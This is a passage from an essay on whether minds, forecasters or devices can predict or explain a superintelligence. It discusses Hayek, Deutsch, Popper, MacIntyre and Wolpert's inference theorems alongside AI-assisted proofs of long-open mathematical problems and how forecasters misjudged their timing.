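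This partly supports Hayek. It proves that nobody can fully master software that reproduces their own thinking, and it applies equally to a committee or a superintelligence. But full mastery is a strict standard, because a single missed question counts as failure. Charlesworth also allows that Anna might accept the same truth if somebody presented it to her as a statement instead of asking her to choose between two opposites.

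A more serious problem for the argument about complexity is that Anna's colleague Ben can predict what D will do, even if he is much less clever than she is. Once he hears her say yes, he knows that D will run for ever. The theorem is only about an agent's reasoning about itself, so it gives no reason why one mind couldn't explain another of equal or greater complexity.

The other possibility is that Anna's thinking depends on genuine randomness that no program can imitate. Charlesworth concludes that in this case nobody could fully comprehend her. Someone who agrees with Salmon that an explanation can be probabilistic will think this too strict.

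### Explanation of the principle

Hayek concedes that we can still give what he calls an "explanation of the principle" of the mind, which means knowing how a kind of thing works without knowing the particulars of any one case. Most of us know roughly how a clock works, but we can't work out from this where the hands of a particular clock will be at a given moment. Even a physicist with a complete theory of how waves form may be unable to predict the shape of the next one to reach the beach. A simpler model applies to more things but gives less detail about each. Hayek regards his own theory of the mind as an explanation of the principle.

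The distinction is one of degree, and Hayek says that, strictly speaking, every explanation is only an explanation of the principle. So our inability to explain a mind fully is less remarkable than it sounded, since we can't fully explain a clock either. With a clock, though, we can usually add as much detail as we want. Hayek argues that this won't work for minds because each mental event is defined by its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining the whole mind.

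That seems too strong. Marsh quotes the neuroscientist Joaquin Fuster, an admirer of the book, who says that although everything in the brain is potentially connected to everything else, connectivity falls off rapidly with distance from an active area. Fuster was answering a different worry, that activity in such a network would spread everywhere at once. But if he is right, an account of one mental process could leave out most of the brain and lose little.

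For a superintelligence, an explanation of the principle might cover how its makers trained it, what they trained it to pursue, and how it stores and retrieves what it knows. Someone could know all this before the system existed. That would not be enough to predict the system's next move, but it might support forecasts like those of the tenant who knows what locksmiths do.

Hayek thinks that knowledge of the principle might let us build a machine that reproduces the workings of a brain and predicts what the brain will do. He sees no contradiction in this, because we already build calculating machines to solve problems we haven't solved. Until such a machine finishes, we know of its results "only that they will satisfy certain conditions". This is close to Vinge's principle, four decades before Vinge's essay. It also weakens the chapter's conclusion, because a person who can't explain a mind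 alone might be able to with a machine's help. The machine would then have to put its explanation in terms the person could learn, as researchers have tried to do with the concepts of a chess program.

### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of ranking minds by what they can understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks human brains are universal in this sense. He thinks human creativity is universal too, so we could arrive at any kind of explanation. He concludes that a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, both of which we can increase with technology.

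His point about universality is a serious problem for Hayek. A very simple universal machine with enough tape can imitate a much more complex one. If the tape counts as part of the machine, then a scientist's notebooks, colleagues and computers count as part of the scientist's mind, and the limit on a single brain has little to do with how people explain things.

The usual reply is that time and memory are finite. Suppose the shortest explanation of some decision ran to a trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, would need about 7,600 years to read it. A million people could divide it and finish in three days, but each would have read only a millionth of it, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have understood the decision.

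Deutsch could say that a trillion words make a bad explanation and that a creative person would find a better one. Scientists often do find better ones, but there is no guarantee that a much shorter explanation exists, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Of all the strings of ones and zeros of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. A superintelligence wouldn't be a random string, and the recipe for training it might be quite short. But following the recipe means building the system, so a short recipe may be of little use to someone who wants to understand the system beforehand.

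Deutsch could also say that we should enlarge our own memories until the trillion words fit. Perhaps we should, but Land would welcome that, since a reader who could then understand the superintelligence might have become one. Deutsch makes a good case that no subject is inherently beyond our understanding, but it doesn't follow that people as they are now could understand a given system in time to act on what they learned.

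### Checking an answer that nobody could find

The trillion-word explanation is hypothetical. In December 2026, an AI system gave mathematicians a five-page answer to a question they had failed to settle for decades.

The question is known as the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the line through the poles is "invariant". In spaces with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers as coordinates, every linear transformation keeps some line in place like this. Mathematicians wanted to know what happens in a Hilbert space of infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles still make sense. Take a linear transformation that never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor. Must it map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space? ("Closed" means that the subspace contains all its own limits.)

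In January 2013, the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). Within days somebody found a gap, and they withdrew the paper. Per Enflo, who had settled the question for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, published another proof that the answer was yes in 2023, but other mathematicians never accepted it.

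The answer is no. On 14 November 2026, an internal research model at the AI company Anthropic found a transformation that leaves no such subspace in place. The company's researchers confirmed the proof and worked with the model on the wording. Anthropic published it on 2 December with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones.

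Outsiders could check the proof quickly. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the auditors rebuilt the Lean proof on their own machine and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. They also tried to make the checks fail. The checker they tested rejected the proof when they withheld an axiom it uses, and the proof no longer went through when they deleted the word "closed" from the problem, which makes the theorem false. They finished the audit four days after publication, and by then the mathematician Cătălin Badea had written a step-by-step account for human readers.

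A checking program can't verify that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians were asking about. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that people still have to compare the two. The auditors traced the formal definitions back to their basic terms and found that they matched the Hilbert-space problem.

In another case that year, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem dating from 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next day.

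Computer scientists have long suspected that finding a solution is generally harder than checking one. It takes some trial and error to discover which two numbers multiply to give 8,633, but only a moment to confirm that 89 and 97 do. The conjecture P ≠ NP, as Charlesworth paraphrases it, is that some problems have a quick method of checking a solution but no quick method of finding one.

So people can sometimes check, and even understand, what they could not have discovered. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* had warned that a stronger system's move might not break down into steps that fit a human mind, but this one did. The example counts against the stronger view that people cannot explain anything they could not have found, though not against Yampolskiy's inference that anyone who could predict a system's decisions could also make them, since nobody predicted this construction.

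It helps much less with explaining the mind that made the discovery. The paper records that on 5 November the model read a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month on a related, easier problem. OpenAI had kept the blocks of its construction apart, whereas the model linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. Many human discoveries are less well documented. But the five pages don't explain why this change occurred to the model after so many people had missed it, and no proof checker can supply the reason. A superintelligence's advice on how to run a hospital or end a war would not come with a formal statement that a computer could check.

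## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Nobody foresaw the construction that settled the invariant subspace problem. The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that no one, however clever, can foresee what they will only later discover. His target was historicism, his name for the view that social scientists should find laws of history and use them to foretell where a society is heading. He had Marxists chiefly in mind. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he sets out a refutation in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

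1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history, comparable to theoretical physics, on which to base historical predictions.
5. Therefore the main aim of historicism is mistaken.

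Hardly anyone disputes the first step. A forecast of world politics made in 1930 would have needed to include the atomic bomb, but physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. The third step is too broad as stated, because some of history depends very little on new knowledge. For example, demographers can estimate how many people will be sixty in 2080, because all of them are already alive. Popper immediately narrows his conclusion, ruling out the prediction of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. He still allows economists to predict what will happen under stated conditions. These limits don't help much with forecasting AI, because AI progress consists largely of new knowledge.

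For the second step, Popper argues that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He finds this convincing but admits that it is not a proof, and he refers readers to his earlier work for the proof.

### A machine that predicts its own results

Popper published the proof in his 1950 paper "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". Many people had believed that under Newton's physics, a mind that knew the position and speed of every particle could calculate the whole future. Popper replaces this mind with a calculating machine, which is itself a physical object. The machine receives the laws of physics and a description of present conditions, then takes some time to produce a prediction. Popper asks whether the machine could predict its own future results.

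To predict its own output, the machine needs a description of its present state. Taking in the description changes that state, so the description is immediately out of date, and updating it would change the machine again. The prediction may also come too late. If the only way to find out what the machine will print at noon is to go through every step it will go through before noon, it can't have the answer any earlier. Popper says that this applies to human scientists as well as to machines. He extends it to societies of predictors that exchange results, and concludes that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

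Kleene's theorem eases the problem of self-description, but the problem of time remains unless the machine has a shortcut to its later results. A machine that prints the multiples of seven in order can calculate at the start that its thousandth result will be 7,000, but it then already has that result and only has to print it later.

Popper wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a simpler proof. For the claim that no predictor can predict *all* its own results, there is a very short one. A prediction is itself a result, so the first result a machine ever produces can't be one that it had predicted. This is airtight but establishes little, since a single unpredicted result on the first morning is enough to make it true. (David Wolpert has since proved a much more general theorem about devices that predict the world they belong to.)

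According to the new-knowledge argument, the version that matters for forecasting, anyone who states a future discovery has already made it. A lucky guess doesn't refute this, because it becomes knowledge only when somebody shows that it is right.

### Predictors on the outside

Popper's proof applies to predictors that forecast themselves, but an outsider can predict discoveries that are new to the people making them. A geometry teacher who already knows Pythagoras' theorem can seal the proof in an envelope on Monday and predict that her class will work it out by Friday. A superintelligence that kept its results to itself could predict human discoveries in the same way. If it published them, we would learn them from it instead of discovering them ourselves.

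People who want to forecast a superintelligence are also outside the system they are predicting, but that helps only a predictor who knows more than the system does. These forecasters know less, like students trying to guess what their teacher will say next term.

Popper's argument differs from the capability-gap argument, though the two are similar for mathematics. A proof follows from axioms that mathematicians already have, so they lack only time and ingenuity, and a cleverer forecaster might supply both. In physics, however, the mass of an undiscovered particle may not follow from anything already known, in which case even the cleverest forecaster has to wait for the experiment.

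### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives an informal version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the hub and the spokes, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

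The argument works for the wheel because most of the invention is in the idea. Some other inventions are harder to build than to describe. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites that would stay above one point on the equator, and engineers first put one there in 1964. People in 1945 could have learned from Clarke what would be in the sky twenty years later, even if he counts as the satellite's inventor and the engineers merely built it, as MacIntyre could say.

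The Stone Age forecaster also made his task harder by naming the wheel. He could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones than dragging them. His friend would have understood this, and they could have bet on it. We can similarly describe a superintelligence by what it could do, so people can argue about when one will arrive without knowing how to build one.

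A forecaster can sometimes name the kind of method as well. In 1714, when Parliament was considering a prize for finding a ship's longitude, Isaac Newton told it that one way would be to use a watch that kept exact time at sea, but that nobody had yet made one. John Harrison eventually did, and his watch kept good time on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761. Newton had not said how such a watch would work, and figuring that out took Harrison decades.

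Something similar happened in 2026 with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. Terence Tao (2026) wrote on 3 September that a mainly AI-generated answer was an "increasingly realistic" prospect. Five days later OpenAI announced that blowup can happen, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The same day, Tao (2026) described the mainstream approach to such questions as searching by computer for a promising candidate and then proving that it behaves as it seems to. In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved a stronger result in this way. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls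 their route "one of the expected paths". So mathematicians knew the route in advance, but they still had to find the candidate and prove that it worked.

None of this helps with a problem that nobody has posed. Before Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, nobody could have estimated when someone would prove it. A superintelligence might answer many questions that we don't yet have the concepts to ask, and MacIntyre's argument applies fully to those answers.

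### Forecasts of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula estimates how many there are below any limit. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula misses by about 130. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, Rubinstein had compiled all 175,187 files and run them through two independent checkers, which found no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

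People had been forecasting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for years, and most expected it to take much longer. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus still pointed to the 2040s (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Days before the proof was announced, the site's central estimate was 2035, and about a month earlier Tao had suggested 2050 (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. After the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10 per cent chance that another of the seven would be solved by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

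Forecasts about AI solving *any* Millennium problem look better, but they varied widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveyed 339 experts, whose median forecast was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In July 2025 the prediction market *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31 per cent chance to the years 2025 to 2029. On the same day, a market with the same title except for capital letters, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave those years 55 per cent. Both markets were small, and the wide gap between them suggests that neither price was very informative.

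Forecasters did better on who would find the proof. In February 2026 traders in the market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of a proof by people and AI together at 20 per cent, by AI alone at 3 per cent, by people alone at 1.7 per cent, and of no proof at 75 per cent. So if a proof came, they thought there was about a four in five chance that it would be a joint effort, which it was. Their 75 per cent is less wrong than it looks, because the market required publication in a prestigious journal. A person working without AI might still have found a proof first. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, records that on the day of Alpöge's announcement Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

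Forecasters did best at predicting the answer. In late 2024, those responding to Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave a 92 per cent chance that if a proof came by 2100, it would show the hypothesis to be true. Stating the result was easy in this case because the hypothesis had been on paper for 167 years, but nobody could have included the proof in a forecast.

Even there, people knew something about the proof's general form. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that a proof would need either new mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas of mathematics". On a first look, Tao thinks the proof draws on the full power of the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. His March remark may turn out to be right, but nobody could have built a proof from it.

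One step, which Alpöge describes in a letter quoted by Mowshowitz, shows how much was missing. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument about a similar hypothesis for function fields, which share many properties with ordinary numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the fact that a function can vanish several times over at one point, as *x*³ does at zero. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The chain would have √*X* links for a sum of length *X*, or a thousand links for a sum of length one million. Anyone who had forecast this step, with reasons, would already have worked out part of the proof.

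### Why the dates were wrong

Popper's argument explains why no forecast contained the chain of theta lifts. It is less clear whether the argument also explains the dates. A Popperian could say it does, because the date of a discovery depends on the discoveries that lead to it. For example, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced that day, which nobody forecasting in September could have allowed for.

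But forecasters could have noticed how fast results were coming without knowing about any particular one. AI had resolved the Jacobian conjecture in July and Navier–Stokes in September, and in October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis that had still produced progress on a related problem. All this was public. Mowshowitz observes that many Metaculus users don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Forecasters seem to have been wrong more because they were slow to learn from the trend than because no one could have known, although that is easy to say afterwards.

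The timeline ends on 16 November, four days before the announcement. During those days Alpöge, like the geometry teacher with her envelope, could predict what mathematicians were about to learn, while the Metaculus forecast was still 2035. Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange in which Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent. When Claude reviewed its errors, the biggest was that it hadn't treated the question as a sign that the proof might already exist.

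Alpöge also correctly predicted in his letter that the proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", though he couldn't say how. Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, more than two hundred times shorter than the original. Rubinstein found that it proves exactly the same five theorems. People have been slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for readers still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. It's safe to predict that somebody will write a better guide, but not yet possible to say what will be in it.

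### The Popperian case against forecasting AI

David Deutsch, who thinks people can in principle understand anything explicable, has done most to apply Popper's argument to technology. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He thinks that attaching a probability doesn't turn prophecy into prediction. We can calculate the odds in Russian roulette because we know how a revolver works, but we can't calculate the odds that civilisation will survive the century, because they depend on what people will discover. He remarks that people in 1900 hadn't conceived of nuclear power or the internet, and so didn't consider them unlikely. Some of his followers conclude that any probability of human-level AI by a given date is prophecy too.

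One reply is that forecasting whether something will happen by a given date doesn't require a list of possible discoveries. The question of whether human-level AI will exist by 2040 has only two answers, and together they cover every route to it, including those nobody has thought of. Similarly, an insurer can price burglary cover without knowing how next year's burglars will get in. But the insurer has decades of claims data, and a forecaster of human-level AI has nothing comparable. Deutsch is right that such a probability rests on much weaker grounds than the odds in roulette. Even so, a weakly grounded forecast with a date can be publicly shown to be wrong, as Popper required of scientific claims. A forecaster who makes hundreds of dated forecasts also builds a record that others can check.

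In *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, Velthoven and Marcus (2024) use the ideas of Popper and Deutsch to assess what AI can do. They start from Popper's view that seeing another white swan doesn't make it more probable that all swans are white. For Popper, knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try to refute them. Velthoven and Marcus argue that AI systems, which adjust probabilities to fit data, work by the method that Popper rejected. They conclude that AI can help scientists as a calculator does but doesn't come up with new explanations. They also endorse Deutsch's view that human-level AI must wait for a breakthrough in philosophy. Deutsch compares expecting it sooner to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. The breakthrough would have to explain how people form and criticise explanations.

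Deutsch's claim that the discovery behind human-level AI will be philosophical is itself a claim about future knowledge. If nobody can predict what future discoveries will contain, it is hard to see how anyone can say what kind of discovery AI will need. Deutsch could answer that his claim follows from a good explanation of creativity and so counts as a prediction. In that case events can count against it, and the Riemann proof does. Alpöge chose the direction and guided the work for months, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Those months of trying ideas and using a proof checker to reject the bad ones also look more like Popper's guessing and refuting than like induction. Velthoven and Marcus might say that a proof in pure mathematics explains nothing about the physical world, but a new physical theory from an AI system would be harder for them to dismiss.

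Popper makes a better objection to much AI forecasting elsewhere in *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he warns against mistaking trends for laws. A trend continues only while the conditions behind it last, so anyone who extends a curve of AI progress needs to explain what those conditions are. Both this warning and the new-knowledge argument apply to careless forecasts in either direction. If nobody can forecast human-level AI, nobody knows that it is far off, though readers often take "nobody can forecast this" to mean "this won't happen soon". Häggström recalls that in September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus (not Velthoven's co-author) accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Popper's argument gave Marcus no grounds for thinking that AI wouldn't solve it.

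## Wolpert's proof that no device can predict everything in its own world

Popper's calculating machine could not predict itself, partly because it ran out of time. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert, then a physicist at NASA, proves a limit that would remain even if the machine had unlimited time and computing power. He applies the result to the intellect Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which could calculate the whole future, and concludes that even a deterministic universe could not contain such an intellect.

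To see why, suppose we ask the intellect, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, because its answer wasn't no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because its answer was no. The mathematics involves little more than this. Wolpert's contribution was to define prediction broadly enough to cover almost anything that gathers information, and then to show that the same argument applies to all of it.

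### What counts as a device

Wolpert noticed that predicting, observing and remembering have the same form. In each case, someone sets something up to answer a chosen question, reaches a conclusion, and succeeds if the conclusion is correct. A weather forecaster who wants to know whether the sky will be cloudy at noon loads a computer with data and reads off the answer. An astronomer points a telescope, and someone who wants to know what she did last Tuesday opens her diary at the right page. An inference device is anything with a setup and a yes-or-no conclusion. Yes-or-no conclusions are enough because a question such as "How warm will it be?" can be split into "Will it be 1 degree?", "Will it be 2 degrees?" and so on.

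The formal version starts with the set *U* of all histories that the universe could have under its laws, each covering the whole of space and time. The forecaster and her computer are physical things, so a complete history *u* already includes how she set the computer up and what she concluded. A device is therefore a pair of functions on *U*:

- the setup *X*(*u*), which includes the question, the data and the program;
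- the conclusion *Y*(*u*), which is yes in some histories and no in others.

Anything else she might want to know is also a function of the history. Call it Γ(*u*), and suppose that it has at least two possible values. The device "weakly infers" Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*,

*Y*(*u*) = yes if and only if Γ(*u*) = γ.

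In words, for each question about Γ there is some way of setting up the device that guarantees a correct answer.

This definition is generous. It puts no limit on how the device works and doesn't require an answer before the event. The setup may even contain the correct answer, and an answer that is right by accident still counts. The only strict requirement is that the device be able to handle every question about Γ. For a yes-or-no fact, there are two questions, "Is it so?" and "Is it not so?" Wolpert calls this requirement "seemingly innocuous" and says that many of his results depend on it.

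### The proof, and a universe with four histories

Let Γ be the opposite of the device's conclusion *Y*, so that Γ is yes exactly when *Y* is no. To infer Γ, the device needs a setup in which *Y* is yes exactly when Γ is yes. In any history with that setup, *Y* would have to be yes exactly when it is no, which is impossible. So the device has no such setup and cannot infer Γ. Since we assumed nothing about the device, every device has something it cannot infer.

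A universe with only four possible histories is enough to show the failure. It contains a forecaster with two possible setups, a sky that is either cloudy or clear at noon, and a lamp that comes on whenever the forecaster answers no.

| History | Setup *X* | Conclusion *Y* | Sky at noon | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | yes | cloudy | off |
| *b* | 1 | no | clear | on |
| *c* | 2 | yes | clear | off |
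| *d* | 2 | no | cloudy | on |

Setup 1 amounts to asking whether the sky will be cloudy, and the forecaster answers correctly in both *a* and *b*. Setup 2 amounts to asking whether it will be clear, and she answers correctly in both *c* and *d*, so she can infer whether the sky will be cloudy or clear.

If the question is whether the lamp will be on, the correct answers down the table are no, yes, no, yes, but hers are yes, no, yes, no. She is wrong in every history, whichever setup we choose. Yet she would always be right about whether the lamp will be *off*, because a yes keeps it off and a no lights it. This is why it matters that the definition requires her to be right about both forms of the question.

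Four histories can be divided into two groups in seven ways, so seven different yes-or-no facts could vary in this universe. Checking each one shows that the forecaster can infer only the sky. The theorem guarantees at least one failure, and sometimes there is only one. If every history had its own setup, for example, she could infer every fact except the lamp.

Wolpert shows that this limit doesn't depend on anyone wiring a lamp to the forecaster. In a deterministic universe, we can take every state in which the device is displaying yes at eleven o'clock and use the laws of physics to work out what each will become by noon the next day. If we ask the device before eleven whether the universe will be *outside* this set of noon states, it cannot be sure of answering correctly.

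The argument also works for the past, with states of the universe from the day before. The device's conclusion today can't affect yesterday's state, but in a deterministic universe yesterday's state determines that conclusion, so the two are still linked. The red-or-green machine doesn't cover this case, because it has to receive the forecast before it can contradict it. However, the only obvious way to pick out these states is to trace them back from the device's own answer, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to ask about them. Wolpert accepts that his limits often don't matter in practice, because we usually care about a few particular questions.

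Wolpert (2017) argues in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that a team of forecasters faces the same limit. Even if a second device were built for the questions that defeat the first, then a third, with a supervisor to choose among them, the supervisor and the team together would be a larger device with its own unanswerable question.

### Two devices that try to predict each other

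Suppose Bob and Alice are forecasters. We ask Bob, "Will Alice answer yes?" and at the same moment ask Alice, "Will Bob answer no?" Whatever they answer, exactly one of them will be wrong. If both answer yes, Alice is wrong, because Bob didn't answer no. If both answer no, Alice is wrong, because Bob did answer no. If their answers differ, Bob is wrong.

Wolpert's theorem about pairs of devices generalises this. If Bob can infer Alice's conclusion, he has a setup that guarantees *Y*<sub>Bob</sub> = *Y*<sub>Alice</sub>. If Alice can infer Bob's, she has a setup that guarantees *Y*<sub>Alice</sub> = not-*Y*<sub>Bob</sub>. Suppose their setups are independent, meaning any setup of Bob's can occur together with any setup of Alice's. Then some history contains both setups, and there *Y*<sub>Bob</sub> = not-*Y*<sub>Bob</sub>, which is impossible. So two independent devices cannot each infer the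 other.

The proof requires that the two forecasters can be set up independently. A second forecaster in the four-history universe could share the first one's setup and answer yes whenever the sky is cloudy. The two would always agree in setup 1 and always disagree in setup 2, so each could infer the other. This is possible only because nobody can set up one without setting up the other in the same way.

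Real forecasters are content to be right most of the time, and a version of Wolpert's theorem covers this case. Alice and Bob each have two possible setups, and separate coin tosses decide which ones they get. Each gets a score for predicting the other, averaged over the two forms of the question, where 1 means always right and 0 means right half the time. Wolpert proves that the product of the two scores cannot exceed 1/4. Both can score 1/2, which means being right three times in four. His formula also implies that if one of them is always right, the other is right only half the time. He compares this trade-off to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though his result has nothing to do with quantum theory.

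### At most one universal device

A general-purpose computer can reproduce what any program would do with any input. Wolpert defines a similar ability for devices, which he calls strong inference. One device strongly infers another if it can put the other into any setup and correctly answer either form of the question about what the other will conclude. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are independent.

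A device is "universal" if it can strongly infer every other device in its universe and weakly infer everything else on the list of facts we are considering. A universe can contain at most one, because two universal devices would have to strongly infer each other, which is impossible. Wolpert, "somewhat tongue in cheek", calls this part of a monotheism theorem. The result doesn't show that a universe contains any such device.

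A device that can predict all the others while none can predict it need not be a superintelligence, because the theorems don't rank devices by intelligence. Suppose a cheap camera is pointed at a superintelligence's screen and reports either whether the screen shows yes or whether it shows no, depending on a switch. The camera infers the superintelligence's conclusion. If the two can be set up independently, the superintelligence cannot infer the camera's. Wolpert also gives an example of two devices that are exact copies of each other, with independent setups, in which one can infer the other. A device can therefore infer another's conclusion without being more complex than it, whereas Hayek thought that a mind could explain only something simpler than itself. So these theorems don't support the capability-gap argument.

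### What the theorems need and what they allow

None of Wolpert's proofs uses chaos, quantum theory, the speed of light or any limit on computing power. They hold even in a universe with only four histories, and would hold even for a machine that could do things no computer can. They also don't require the device to have a description of itself, so they don't use Kleene's theorem about programs that have access to their own text.

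Wolpert also proves that for any single function Γ, some device can infer it. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the device in his proof gives a truthful no to every question. Suppose we want a device that infers whether the sky will be clear or cloudy. For the question "Will it be cloudy?", we give it a setup that occurs only in one history, where the sky is clear, and it answers no. For "Will it be clear?", we give it a setup that occurs only in one history where the sky is cloudy, and it answers no again. Both answers are correct, so the device meets the definition of inference, although it has forecast nothing.

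This loose definition strengthens the impossibility results, because even devices judged this leniently must fail at something. But it also weakens the positive result, which doesn't show whether anyone could build a useful forecaster for Γ.

The laws of physics may be more restrictive than logic alone. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study observers who are made of the same particles as the simple, deterministic world around them and can learn about other things only by interacting with them. Observers who can read their own final state perfectly, but start with only partial information about the state of their measuring equipment, can learn at most half of the variables that describe another object. Observers in this world also face tighter limits when they predict than when they reconstruct the past. In Wolpert's framework, the same limits apply to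 prediction and memory, because his definitions don't depend on the order of events.

### An experiment that contradicts its forecast

Wolpert proves that every device has a question it can't answer, but he doesn't show how to pose such a question in a laboratory. In August 2026, Wani and colleagues described a way to do this with a single-photon experiment that makes the forecast of its own outcome false. The experiment works against any predictor that runs as a program and always finishes by a known deadline.

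The apparatus is a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, a standard optical device. A half-silvered mirror splits a single photon's path in two, and a second one recombines the paths. A phase shifter on one path can delay the light wave there by an angle φ. The photon then reaches detector 0 with probability cos²(φ/2) and otherwise reaches detector 1. Detector 0 always clicks when φ is zero and detector 1 always clicks when φ is π (half a wavelength), so a controller can decide the result by choosing between these two settings.

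Kleene's theorem lets the controller include its own program in the description it gives the predictor. The photon may have to travel through a long optical fibre so that it doesn't reach the phase shifter before the controller has received the forecast and chosen the opposite setting. Wani and colleagues mention an existing control platform that processes measurements and responds in 446 nanoseconds. Light travels about 90 metres through fibre in that time, and a slower predictor would need a longer fibre.

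Randomness doesn't help the predictor. If it tosses a coin to choose its forecast, the controller still reads the forecast and produces the opposite outcome. A second copy of the predictor in the next room, tossing its own coin, would be right half the time by luck. Imperfect equipment would let a few forecasts come true. For example, if the interference were 98 per cent complete, the photon would reach the wrong detector about once in a hundred runs.

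This is a design, which Wani and colleagues don't report having run. They stress that it is a worst case. The recipe produces one specially built experiment for each predictor, and the predictor might still be right about nearly every experiment physicists actually perform.

Their remedy, which they call a "Gödel-safe" design, keeps the forecast away from the controls only during the run. The equipment may still record a forecast about the current run, use it to plan the next one, and respond to its sensors. Engineers can enforce the rule by storing the experiment's description in a separate memory or by leaving out the connection between the predictor and the controls. Existing systems that correct errors in quantum computers comply because they react to measurements and never read their own programs. The rule would prevent a future system from inspecting its queue of pending work during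 a run and adjusting its timing accordingly.

### All programs and one program

Wani and colleagues compare their result with the halting problem and Rice's theorem, which often come up in arguments about AI. The halting problem is the question of whether a program will ever stop. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result on this problem to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

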